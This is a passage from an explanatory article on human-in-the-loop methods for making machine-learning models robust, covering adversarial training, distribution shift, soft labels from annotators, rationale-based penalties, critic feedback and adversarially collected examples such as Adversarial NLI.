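# Human-in-the-loop methods for making machine-learning systems robust, and how they are studied

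## What robustness is and why people might improve it

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input into an answer, such as a photograph into the name of an animal, using a rule that an algorithm has fitted to examples. Robustness is how well the model maintains its performance when its inputs or operating conditions change. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a similar definition from an international standard, under which a robust system maintains its level of performance when circumstances vary. Researchers usually try to improve robustness by changing the algorithm or the data. Human-in-the-loop methods also bring people's judgements into the model's training, testing or operation. Whether this helps depends a good deal on the kind of change the model faces.

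Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, in *A.I. Robustness* (2024), cite two failures of Tesla's driving software. In one, the software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. In the other, someone deliberately fooled the Autopilot by placing stickers on the ground. The first is a failure of natural robustness, the ability to cope with unusual scenes and with natural perturbations, which are unintended changes to an input such as blur, darkness or a typing error. The second is a failure of adversarial robustness, the ability to cope with adversarial examples, which are inputs made or altered on purpose to make a model err.

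### Worst cases and changed conditions

The usual formula for adversarial robustness comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training makes the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer f(x) gets further from the correct label y. Mądry and colleagues put an opponent inside the average:

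E[ max over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here δ is a change to the input x, and E is the average over the data. For each example, the opponent looks for the allowed change that raises the loss the most, and only the loss after that change counts. An image with a small loss when unchanged but a large loss after some allowed change therefore contributes a large loss to the average. Training adjusts the model to lower this average.

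In practice, an algorithm called projected gradient descent chooses the opponent's changes to the image. It starts from a random allowed change. It then works out which direction raises the loss for each pixel, moves every pixel a small step that way, brings any pixel that has passed the allowed limit back within it, and repeats these steps. The model then trains on the resulting image with the original label.

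The formula's guarantee depends on which changes are allowed. Usually, no pixel may change by more than some small amount. A model with a very small worst-case loss is safe against every change within that limit, but has no guarantee outside it. A sticker on the road changes a few pixels by much more than the usual limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Mądry and colleagues chose the limit as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and left better notions of perceptual similarity to future work.

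Natural robustness needs no opponent. The trouble there is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023) gives the simplest measure:

accuracy gap = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy on training-like data

Accuracy on shifted data is also called out-of-distribution accuracy. A robust model has a gap near zero, and most models have a negative one. The gap can mislead by itself, since a model that guesses at random has no gap either. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give an example in which one model drops from 80% to 75% under a shift and another drops from 90% to 76%. The second loses almost three times as much accuracy but is still slightly better on the shifted data. To separate robustness from plain accuracy,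 they define effective robustness as accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy expected there from an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. They estimate the expected accuracy by fitting a trend through 78 ordinary models. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* makes the more basic objection that measures built on accuracy lack a theoretical justification, though most studies still report them.

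Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, all from 2020 or earlier, under 213 conditions and found that, in most cases, success against computed perturbations carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. Adversarially trained models did hold up better than the trend predicted across neighbouring video frames, by an average of 6.7 points in one test. But for one common type of model, accuracy on those frames averaged 8.5 points lower with the robustness training than without it.

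### A detector that learned grass

In this invented example, a company trains a cow detector on photographs from farms. The detector is right on 98% of photographs with grass and 40% of those without. Of every 1,000 test photographs, 950 have grass. The detector gets 19 of those wrong and 30 of the other 50, so it scores 95.1%, and the company ships it. Customers then install it at feedlots, on roads and along a beach, where only half the photographs have grass. Per 1,000 photographs, the same detector now makes 10 errors on those with grass and 300 on those without, so its score falls to 69%.

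Grass is a spurious feature here because it predicts the answer in the training data but has no real bearing on whether the animal is a cow.

The company could not have discovered the problem from its test score. Its test photographs came from the same source as its training photographs, so 95% of them had grass too, and a test set ten times the size would have given the same 95.1%. An engineer who sorted the test photographs by grass would find the 30 errors, but nothing in the data marks grass as the thing to sort by, rather than the breed or the hour of the day. The data also could not show that half of all future photographs would lack grass. A person who knew where the detector would be used could have foreseen the problem before training began.

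*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels a commercial recognition service gave to photographs of cows. For a cow on a pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, the top five labels concerned water, sand and the absence of people, all with a confidence of 0.97 or above, and none was "cow". Researchers call a case that a model gets wrong with high confidence an unknown unknown, because nothing flags it. The beach photograph comes close to being one, since the output gives a reader no reason to check it.

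Beery and colleagues then measured the effect with camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. They took 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on images from ten of them. It named the wrong animal in 19.06% of images taken on other days at the same sites and 41.04% of images from new sites, though the species were much the same. Cropping each image to the animal cut the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the error at new sites was still more than double the error at the original ones. Background was therefore a large part of the problem but not all of it; camera type, lighting and angle also vary from site to site. These models date from 2018, but the problem seems to persist, since *WildIng* (2026) presents a model built for geographical shift in wildlife images and tests it on the same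 American data.

### Who acts on a model, and when

The camera-trap project also shows how many people contribute to a model before anyone uses it. Biologists first collect the data, choosing where the cameras go and returning once a month to change batteries and memory cards. They are domain experts, people who know the field in which the model will work, and their choice of sites determines which backgrounds appear in the data.

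The biologists then labeled the images by species and threw out empty frames. Crowdworkers, who are paid per task to label or write data online, drew a box around each animal. Three to ten of them worked on every image as a check on one another.

Practitioners, the people who build, test or maintain machine-learning systems, handle training and testing. They choose the model, how to vary the training images (Beery and colleagues cropped, mirrored and recoloured theirs), when to stop training and which data to hold out for testing. Beery and colleagues held out whole sites and found an error of 41% on them. Had they only held out other days at familiar sites, they would have reported an error of about 19%, and the higher error at new sites would have gone unmeasured. NIST says more generally that test sets should represent the conditions of expected use.

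After deployment, operators run the model and deal with its mistakes. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, a 2026 study of factory inspection, the quality engineers who already review a detector's errors also correct them by editing the stored record of what a normal item looks like. This requires neither retraining nor a machine-learning engineer. Practitioners monitor the system's performance for as long as it runs, and users, who may be the first to notice a wrong answer, can report it. NIST wants risk management to continue throughout a system's life and suggests also drawing on people outside the organisation.

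The phrase "in the loop" can make these methods sound more like supervision than they are. *Humanwashing* (2026) accepts the term for systems in which people's feedback improves the model over repeated rounds, but adds that such learning loops are not designed to provide oversight. An engineer who corrects a model's past errors improves its future versions without checking the decisions it is making now.

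### The case for people

The cow detector illustrates the main argument for involving people, which is that they know things about the setting that are in no data set. They may know that the customer has a feedlot, that the factory will change its lamps in March, or that nurses at the second hospital photograph wounds from further away. A person can pass on such a fact in one sentence, but no number of farm photographs would reveal that the customer has a feedlot.

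People can also name features that should not affect a model's output, such as the background of a photograph. An instruction to ignore the background applies to every photograph, while a label corrects only one, but there has to be a way to get the instruction into the model. *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (2025) describes one attempt, for models that mark which pixels belong to an object. People act as critics, correcting the output and indicating why it was wrong, for instance that the model relied on texture instead of the object's edges. The aim is for each correction to apply to other images as well.

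The worst-case formula also doesn't specify which changes preserve meaning, so whoever picks the allowed changes has to decide. A limit on pixel changes works tolerably for photographs but has no obvious counterpart in text. Replacing "film" with "movie" in a review leaves the verdict intact, while deleting one "not" reverses it, although both edits touch a single word. An attack only counts if the correct answer stays the same, and for now the standard for that is human judgment. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, accordingly treats people as inventors of adversarial prompts, evaluators and expert teachers.

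People also used to have the advantage of being better at the task than models. Taori and colleagues noted in 2020 that people scored about the same on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as on a replication of it, while every ordinary model lost accuracy on the replication.

### The case against

People's advantage over models has mostly gone, at least for recognising objects in distorted pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs or covering it with stickers. In a darkened laboratory, nineteen people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 categories, making 11,400 choices in all. The researchers also tested 58 vision models on the same distortions. The best model beat the best person by a wide margin on three of the six. On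 the other three they were about level, though people still did better on the most extreme version of one distortion, which replaces the picture with bent vertical lines.

This result does not show how well people do in general. The participants were students with a few seconds per picture, and the experiment tested their vision, not their knowledge of where a detector would be used. People and models also often made different errors. Their agreement was between 0 and 0.4, on a scale where 0 means that two observers agree in their errors no more than chance would produce and 1 means that they err on exactly the same images. So a person may still catch some of what a model misses, even if the model is more accurate on average.

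The more ordinary objection is the amount of human work involved. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes labelling as labour-intensive and time-consuming, and cites surveys in which data scientists spend about 80% of their time processing data. Beery and colleagues say that sorting camera-trap images by hand severely limits how much data biologists can use.

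People are inconsistent, too. Some of the crowdworkers drew more precise boxes than others. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) notes that people who label data can make mistakes. Theoretical work on active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples for a person to label, treats the person's labels as true. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, writes that automation can reduce its operators' awareness of the situation, bias their decisions and weaken their manual skills.

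Adding more people averages out individual mistakes but doesn't correct errors that everyone shares. If a coyote stands behind a bush at night, ten labellers may all mark the frame as empty. Biologists get the extra information they need by checking the neighbouring frames. Similarly, a team trying to foresee the situations a system will face will overlook feedlots if no one on the team has ever visited one.

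Training on more data is a rival method that needs none of this. In Taori and colleagues' 2020 tests, larger and more varied training sets were the only thing that improved robustness to several natural shifts, though they fell far short of closing the gap. Variety seems to matter more than size. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), enlarging a training set without changing its mix of content does not change effective robustness. Developers have since trained models on enormous collections of web data, and those models do well on the older tests.

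Researchers dispute how much of that is robustness. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) attributes the success of CLIP, a widely used image model, on sketches and other renditions largely to having such images in its training data. Li and colleagues make the same point about blur and image-compression artefacts, which are common on the web. The distinction hardly matters for a cow detector trained on plenty of images of cows on beaches, because the beach is then no longer a shift, but it does matter for conditions that nobody has photographed and uploaded. Even so, the best models did well on the six new distortions, which Li and colleagues interpret as real progress on unexpected input.

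They also trained a strong model further on some 336,000 images to which a program had applied the same six distortions. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. They suspect that the model relied partly on spurious features, and do not recommend the procedure as a route to general robustness. Still, once somebody has said what the change will be, a program can often produce the examples, so people seem better value for predicting changes than for labelling images.

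Tocchetti and colleagues argue that few robustness studies involve people, and that those that do tend to disregard the difficulties people face in practice.

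## Training on people's doubts and reasons

A labeller who types "cat" under a photograph usually knows more than the label records. The animal may be so blurred that the labeller nearly typed "dog", and the labeller also knows that the sofa under it is irrelevant. Ordinary training uses neither this doubt nor the reasons for the label. Soft labels include the doubt by giving each class a share, for example the share of people who chose it. To include the reasons, training can use rationales, which are the parts of the input, or the reasons in words, that people give for a label.

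### Learning from a split vote

Image classifiers usually train with a loss called cross-entropy, which works with single labels and soft labels alike:

L = − Σ q(c) log p(c)

Here q(c) is the share the label gives to class c, p(c) is the model's probability for that class, and the sum runs over all classes.

Suppose 50 people look at a blurred photograph, and 35 say cat and 15 say dog. A dataset with single labels records only the majority answer, so q(cat) is 1 and the loss is −log p(cat). When the model raises its prediction for cat from 0.7 to 0.9, the loss falls from 0.357 to 0.105, and it keeps falling as the prediction approaches 1. With a soft label, q(cat) is 0.7 and q(dog) is 0.3. The loss is then 0.611 for a cat prediction of 0.7, 0.765 for 0.9, and 1.389 for 0.99. It is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares of people who gave each answer, so training discourages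 more confident predictions.

Keeping all 50 votes as separate labels and averaging their losses gives the same figure, so a soft label still counts the minority votes. When the model predicts cat with probability 0.9, each of the 35 cat votes has a loss of 0.105 and each of the 15 dog votes has a loss of 2.303, which averages to 0.765.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, give a reason to expect that training on people's doubts will improve robustness. A network that confuses a dog with a cat has learned something about their resemblance, and will probably generalise better than one that confuses a dog with a truck. When people disagree about how to label an image, their split votes show which categories it resembles. This information should matter most for images unlike those in the training data.

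They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog, ship and truck. They recruited 2,571 people through Amazon's crowdwork site to sort 200 images each, with an obvious image every 20 trials to check their attention. After dropping 14 people who failed the checks, they had 511,400 judgements, about 51 for each of 10,000 images. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, cost roughly $3,900 in wages, at $1.50 per 200 images.

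Peterson and colleagues then trained eight kinds of network on the same images, once with single labels and once with soft labels, and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar pictures. The most distant test set, ImageNet-Far, contained animals and objects outside the original categories, such as zebras, which counted as horses, and ibexes, which counted as deer. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on ImageNet-Far. Every network improved on every test set, and the gains were larger on more distant sets, as the researchers had predicted. The gains were still small, and the accuracy gap between the familiar and the most distant images shrank from 34.1 points to 33.1.

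The networks' confidence changed more than their accuracy. Cross-entropy on ImageNet-Far fell from 2.9 to 1.8, because networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less so when they were right. This is useful even if accuracy doesn't improve, because someone might check a wrong answer given with low confidence.

### Soft labels under attack

Peterson and colleagues claim robustness in the title of their 2019 paper, but their evidence is weaker for adversarial examples than for shifted images. They first used the fast gradient sign method, which works like projected gradient descent but stops after a single step. Under this attack, soft labels gave higher accuracy than single labels in five of the eight networks, lower accuracy in two and the same accuracy in one. The largest gain was from 17% to 29%. Projected gradient descent reduced accuracy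 to 0% in every network trained on single labels and to 1% in every network trained on soft labels.

They base their case for robustness more on the loss, which was about half as high after the single-step attack and rose more slowly under the repeated one. They conclude that an attacker has to work much harder. But a network that has learned to make less confident predictions will have a lower loss on its wrong answers for that reason alone, and the attacker has still made it answer wrongly.

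An experiment by Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, supports this reading. They changed the labels of 900 training images and measured the loss after the same single-step attack. The loss averaged 15.5 with single labels, 8.8 with CIFAR-10H labels, and 10.2 with labels that spread the probability evenly over the classes and so contained no human judgement. The margins of error are wide, but most of the apparent benefit seems to come from making the network's predictions less confident, which a program can do without human annotators.

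Knowing which classes people confuse has some benefit in training. Peterson and colleagues compared their human labels with *mixup*, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, and found that the human labels made networks' uncertainty more like people's. They also tried a simpler compromise in which every cat photograph gets the same soft label, averaged over all cats. This captured part of the benefit, but less than the image-by-image labels.

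### Asking one person instead of fifty

Fifty votes per image is a lot to collect, and the votes can still miss labellers' doubt entirely. If every labeller thinks an image is 51% likely to show a cat and 49% likely to show a dog, all fifty will vote cat, and the soft label will be 100% cat even though nobody was confident. This happens because votes measure disagreement between people, not each person's own uncertainty.

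Collins and colleagues therefore asked people directly how uncertain they were. Each of 248 people named the most likely class for an image and gave it a probability, named a second class if they wished, and ticked any classes that the image definitely didn't show. If someone gave 70% to truck and 20% to automobile, the remaining 10% was split equally among the classes they hadn't ruled out. The researchers collected 6,200 labels for 1,000 images, most of which they chose because the CIFAR-10H voters had disagreed about them.

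Labels from about six people per image gave results comparable to votes from 51 people, but each label took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a plain vote. The table shows the total time per image and the loss after the single-step attack when training draws one person's label at a time. Collins and colleagues estimated the time for the middle row by assuming that each of the five things they asked for takes equally long.

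| What each person gives | People per image | Seconds per person | Total seconds | Loss after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class (Peterson and colleagues) | 51 | 1.8 | 92 | 8.58 |
| The two likeliest classes, without probabilities | 6 | 12.8 | 77 | 8.64 |
| Two classes with probabilities, plus classes ruled out | 6 | 32 | 192 | 8.41 |

The differences in the last column are far smaller than the margins of error (about 1.5 to 1.9). Collins and colleagues argue that the probabilities are worth collecting, and their full labels scored best on some other measures. But asking for two plausible classes looks about as good for robustness to attack and takes less than half the time.

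The method makes more sense where labellers are scarce. With a single labeller per image, the full soft label reduced the loss after attack from 19.2 to 12.6. A hospital that can get one radiologist for an afternoon, but not fifty, may find half a minute per image worthwhile. However, Collins and colleagues tested only crowdworkers on ten everyday classes, and they say it is hard to imagine anyone marking the impossible classes among a thousand. They also warn that 50% may not mean the same thing to different people.

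Peterson and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the number of votes needed. About 30% of their images accounted for most of the uncertainty, so a project could collect a few votes on every image, then collect more only on the ones people disagree about.

Those images also turn out to be where models fail. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, define the label uncertainty of an image as

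1 − (share of votes for the assigned label) + (largest share for any other label)

For the blurred cat, the label uncertainty is 1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.6. A unanimous image scores 0, a tie scores 1, and an image whose label everyone thinks is wrong scores 2. In tests on CIFAR-10H, the errors of leading models fell in regions with much higher label uncertainty than random sets of images. Both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack depended heavily on label uncertainty.

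This led them to revise estimates of how robust any classifier could be. Earlier estimates considered only how images are distributed and ignored their labels, so shuffling the labels would not have changed the estimated limit. Zhang and Evans restricted the calculation to classifiers that, like real ones, make their errors on images people find uncertain, and got a much lower limit. They attribute part of what looks like a failure of training to ambiguity in the images, which no choice of loss function will remove. They propose letting a model decline to answer in such cases.

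A split vote among labellers is useful only if it reflects ambiguity in the picture. Fifteen people might have chosen "dog" because the photograph is ambiguous or because they were rushing, and the soft label, which records the share of votes for each class, would be the same either way. The attention checks in CIFAR-10H catch the most careless labellers, but a soft label can't reveal a mistake that every labeller makes, such as overlooking a coyote behind a bush.

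Soft labels also don't help the cow detector that learned to rely on grass. People have no doubt that a cow in a field is a cow, so all fifty vote "cow", and the soft label is the same as a single person's label. To fix the detector, people have to provide something other than their doubt about the answer.

### Teaching a model what resembles what

Models could be trained on people's sense of which things are alike. A vision model turns each image into a long list of numbers, its representation, and treats images with similar lists as similar. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ordinary classifier places pictures of lizards close to pictures of some plants and fruits because they share textures, colours or backgrounds. People group lizards with other animals. A classifier that relies on colour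 and background will probably fail when an object appears in an unusual setting, such as on a beach.

Muttenthaler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind and universities in Berlin, began with an existing collection of 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people. Each person had seen three pictures and picked the odd one out. Picking the truck from a cat, a dog and a truck amounts to judging that the cat and the dog are the most similar pair. For a model, the researchers computed a similarity score S for each pair from the representations, and turned the scores into a probability:

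P(a and b are the closest pair) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)]

If the cat and dog pair scores 2 and the other two pairs score 0, its probability is 7.39 / 9.39, or about 79%. Training compares these probabilities with people's, much as cross-entropy did with the split vote. Since people gave only a choice each time, the researchers estimated their doubt with a separate statistical model of how people choose.

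The researchers first adjusted the representations of one large vision model, stretching and shifting them until its choices resembled people's, instead of training the final models directly on people's answers. An extra term in the loss preserved the fine distinctions that the model already made well. The adjusted model, called the teacher, matched people's choices on 61.7% of new trios. The best achievable figure is about 66.7%, because people disagree with one another. The researchers then used the teacher to label ten million new trios drawn from ImageNet, and trained other vision models on those labels. This extended the people's answers from 1,854 images to a collection of more than a million.

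On trios from broadly different categories, the original models agreed with people 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. After training, they agreed 66% to 69% of the time. They could exceed the 62% rate at which individual people agreed with one another because the researchers scored the models against the majority's answer.

The models also became more robust, improving on all four tests in which the training and test images come from different subgroups of the same category. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Muttenthaler and colleagues write that this is comparable to the best methods designed for the purpose. When a model had to learn new classes from one example each, it did better in 32 of 40 comparisons.

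These gains are larger and broader than those from soft labels in 2019, and they were made on much stronger models. They also required no new labelling for training, although collecting the original 4.7 million answers took considerable resources. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that their models ignore context, whereas people may group a tomato with a ball or with a cucumber depending on what else is on the table. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) has since taken up that problem. They also note that people from different cultures may group things differently, and that human judgement has flaws that nobody would want to copy.

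### Are human-like models more robust?

Much of this work assumes that a model will fail less often if it processes images more as people do. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* puts this cautiously, saying that knowing where networks differ from people can help in developing more robust systems. Copying people seems reasonable because they easily recognise a cow on a beach.

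The 2025 results are good evidence that training on human similarity judgements can improve robustness. They don't show that robust models generally need to resemble people, and there are reasons to doubt it. For one, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that making ImageNet models larger improved their accuracy without consistently bringing their similarity judgements closer to people's. Food and animals were easy to recover from the networks' representations, but the match was weak for sports-related or royal objects.

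Of the eight networks Peterson and colleagues studied, those whose confidence least resembled people's tended to be the easiest to attack. But the network that best withstood the single-step attack, with 39% accuracy after training on ordinary labels, was not among the three that matched people most closely. The models that did better than people on Li and colleagues' distorted images also often made mistakes on different images than people did, so some models seem to be robust for different reasons than people are.

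Training a model to resemble people can also fail to help, because people use backgrounds too. Someone who glimpses a large brown shape in a pasture will correctly guess that it is a cow, but will be relying on the grass, as the detector does. Unlike the detector, people can say that the grass shouldn't count, and they can use a rationale to tell the model so.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) shows how to put such a statement into the loss. Its motivating case, from earlier work by Caruana and colleagues, is a model of hospital readmission for pneumonia, which learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Patients with asthma did well in the data because they had received better care, so a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have put them in danger. A doctor can spot this error at once but can't fix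 it by relabeling, because the labels are all correct.

In their method, a person marks the parts of an input that should not matter. The marks form a grid A, in which A_nd is 1 if part d of example n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. For a photograph, the parts are the pixels. The loss has three terms:

L = (cross-entropy) + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d [A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_k(x_n)]² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term rewards right answers, as before, and the last is a routine penalty on large values of the model's internal parameters θ. The middle term is new. Its derivative measures how much the model's log-probabilities, summed over the classes k, would change if pixel d changed slightly. A large derivative, positive or negative, means that the model is sensitive to that pixel. Multiplying by A drops every pixel that the person did not mark, and squaring penalizes large derivatives of either sign. The number λ₁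 sets the weight of reasons relative to answers. Ross and colleagues usually chose 1,000, which made the two terms about equally large.

For example, a detector with two outcomes, cow and no cow, might add up weighted evidence and turn the total into a probability p of a cow, with a weight w on the amount of grass. The slope inside the brackets is then w(1 − 2p). If w is 2 and the detector is 90% sure of a cow, the slope is −1.6 and its square is 2.56. Cutting w to 0.5 while keeping p at 0.9, by relying more on the animal's shape, reduces the square to 0.16. The answer is just as good and the penalty is a sixteenth as large, so training moves the detector away from relying on grass. The slope of the plain probability would have been only 0.18 at the start, and closer to zero for a surer detector, which may be why penalising logarithms worked better in the tests.

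Ross and colleagues penalise reliance on irrelevant parts of the input but do not reward reliance on relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how sensitive the model's output should be to a relevant part. For an easy example, low sensitivity may be right. They also prefer a penalty to deleting the pixels people mark as irrelevant, because the marks are imprecise and a stray stroke across a cow's leg should not remove the leg.

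To test the method, the researchers built datasets with a known trap. In the simplest, tiny coloured images could be sorted by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule, but it switched to the other when the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant. The switch took about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, but only 50 when every training batch included some of them. Across a wide range of intermediate penalties and numbers of marked examples, the network used a mixture of both rules.

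A second dataset resembles the cow problem more closely. Ross and colleagues added a grey patch to one corner of each picture in a set of handwritten digits. The patch's shade revealed the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. The network scored 99.6% in training but only 55% in the test, where it had reached 96% without the patches. They report that the penalty overcame the problem. No annotators took part in these experiments. The researchers had added the misleading features themselves, so they knew where these were and used a program to mark them.

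They also offer a method for when nobody knows which inputs to mark as irrelevant. They train a model, mark the inputs it relies on most as irrelevant, and train another. Repeating this gives a series of models that reach their answers in different ways, and an expert picks the one whose reasons make sense. With the coloured images, the second model found the other rule, and the third did no better than guessing because no useful rules were left. The expert judges a handful of models instead of marking a thousand pictures, but one of those models has to have learned the sensible rule.

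### Correcting the explanation as training goes on

Marks are cheaper if people only make them where the model has gone wrong. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Right for the Right Scientific Reasons by Interacting with Their Explanations*, put a scientist into the training loop for this purpose. The model gives its answer together with an explanation, such as a map of the pixels that influenced it. The scientist corrects the answer, the explanation or both, and training continues with the correction. (People also use such explanations to look for faults in finished models, which is a separate job.)

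Their main case concerned diseased sugar beet leaves. The network classified the leaves accurately but relied partly on the growth medium around them, and the scientist's feedback led it to rely on the leaf tissue instead. A conventional labeller could not have helped, because the network's answers were already right, and an accuracy score would not have revealed the problem.

In text, marking usually means highlighting words. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2022) studied models that predict whether one sentence follows from another, which are known to exploit quirks of their training data. The researchers trained a model to put more attention on the words that appeared in people's written explanations of the correct answers. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each word contributes.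 Performance improved on the original kind of data and on datasets from other sources, and the model put less attention on punctuation and filler words.

People disagree about which passages to highlight, just as they disagree about labels. *MARTA*, by Arous, Dolamic and colleagues (2021), estimates how reliable each crowdworker is while it trains the classifier on the workers' highlighted passages, so that a careless worker's highlights count for less. The researchers report more accurate classification and better explanations, but a method can deliver both without making the classifier more robust to shifted data.

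### When reasons make no difference

In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) studied models that work in two stages. A selector picks out the part of a text that bears on the answer, called the rationale, and a predictor sees only that part. Such a model should be able to withstand an attacker who inserts misleading text, because the selector can leave the insertion out. Across five tasks, the two-stage models showed some promise but had trouble when the selector was sensitive to the position or wording of the inserted text. Training the selector on rationales marked by people did not always help.

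Whether people's marks helped seems to depend on what they covered. In the grey-patch experiment, people marked exactly what changed between training and test. In the text experiments, they highlighted the words that support the answer in an ordinary passage. A selector can learn to pick out such words perfectly and still choose an inserted sentence, because the attacker wrote it to look like support and no one had marked such sentences as irrelevant. Stacey and colleagues' model was tested on other people's datasets, where highlights of the relevant words were apparently enough, since the quirks of the original data were less useful there and nobody was trying to imitate good evidence.

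Even a well-placed mark can fail, because training only acts on what the loss measures. The penalty of Ross and colleagues measures slopes at the training examples. A cow detector might add a fixed bonus to its "cow" score whenever more than half the picture is green. In a photograph that is 80% green, slightly changing one grass pixel doesn't affect the bonus, so the slope and the penalty are both zero, but the detector will still fail on cows at the beach. Ross and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem, that slopes can be too small to be informative for examples far from the boundary between two classes.

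A model can also use a marked feature indirectly. If a person marks the grass, the detector may pick up the green light that grass reflects onto the animal's belly, which nobody thought to mark. Something similar can happen with attention in text models, which mix information between words over many layers. By the time a model attends to a highlighted word, that word's representation may already contain information from words the person left out. To confirm that a rationale worked, a team therefore has to test the model on cases where the spurious feature is missing or misleading, because the explanations can look right even if the model still uses that feature.

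### Critics who say why

The October 2025 paper on human critics, *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals*, includes tests of that sort. Its models assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as sky, trees or buildings. The interface highlights regions where the model's prediction is uncertain or seems to rely on colour or texture. The critic clicks on a region, the tool selects the connected pixels that resemble it, and the critic assigns the right class. The corrections address three kinds of error: relying on a superficial cue, such as "blue means sky"; misplacing a boundary; and relying too much on position, such as by treating anything green at the top of a picture as a plant.

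The researchers report gains on 480 images from 80 environmental monitoring sites, with whole sites held out for testing. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, divided it by the total area the two cover, and averaged the result over the classes. This score rose by 8 to 9 points for three models, for example from 59.7% to 68.5%, and by 2 to 3 points on two standard collections. When the researchers deliberately trained models to associate blue with sky, their method reduced errors on blue buildings by 41%. Correcting an image took 24 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for labelling every pixel.

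It is less clear that the reasons were responsible. The published loss adds two terms to the usual one, which compare the model's output with the corrected labels in the region the critic changed and in similar regions of other images. Neither term includes the critic's reason, so two critics who relabel the same blue patch as "building" give the model identical training signals, even if one did so because the model relied on colour and the other because the model misread the position. The reason may still help indirectly by leading people to more useful corrections, and the twelve participants said that the interface helped them understand the failures. To separate the effect of the reasons from that of the corrections, an experiment would need a second group who corrected the same regions without seeing or giving reasons.

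The system also finds similar regions partly by colour and texture, the cues that many corrections are meant to discourage. If a critic relabels a blue wall as "building", the system could in principle copy that label to a patch of blue sky. To limit this, it copies a correction automatically only when the match is close and comparing the model's own representations gives the same result as comparing colour. It can refer weaker matches to a person. After 50 corrected images, the system was making 62% of the edits by itself.

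## People writing examples that the model gets wrong

The critics who clicked on street scenes corrected a model's output on existing images. People can also create new inputs, which for text only requires typing. In adversarial data collection, people write examples while a live model responds, and the examples it gets wrong are added to the data for training or testing the next model. In counterfactual editing, people change an existing example just enough to change its label.

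Both methods aim to reduce a model's reliance on spurious features. Suppose a model has learned to treat any sentence containing "not" as a contradiction. Someone who can watch the model's answers will soon notice this and can write a sentence that contains "not" but isn't a contradiction. Training on that sentence then penalizes the model for following the rule. Unlike the people marking irrelevant pixels, the writer doesn't have to know the rule in advance.

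### How a round works

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a short passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Crowdworkers received a passage and a target label, and had to write a statement that fit the label but the model got wrong.

In an invented example, the passage is "The island ferry runs every day except in January, when it goes in for repairs", and the target label is "definitely incorrect". The worker first writes "The ferry runs all year round". The model gets this right, so the worker tries "You can take the ferry on New Year's Day". The model answers "definitely correct", perhaps because it hasn't connected New Year's Day with January. The worker then notes why the model probably went wrong. In the real project, workers had five tries per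 passage in the first round and ten in later rounds, and earned a bonus for each confirmed success.

The model may have been right and the writer wrong, so Nie and colleagues showed each apparent failure to two other people. If both agreed with the writer, the example counted as a model error. If they disagreed with each other, a third person broke the tie, and the researchers threw out examples that remained in dispute. Overall, the model's answer differed from the writer's label on 18.5% of examples, but checkers confirmed only 9.5% as the model's errors. About half of the apparent failures were not confirmed, so a project that skipped this step would have trained its model on many wrong labels.

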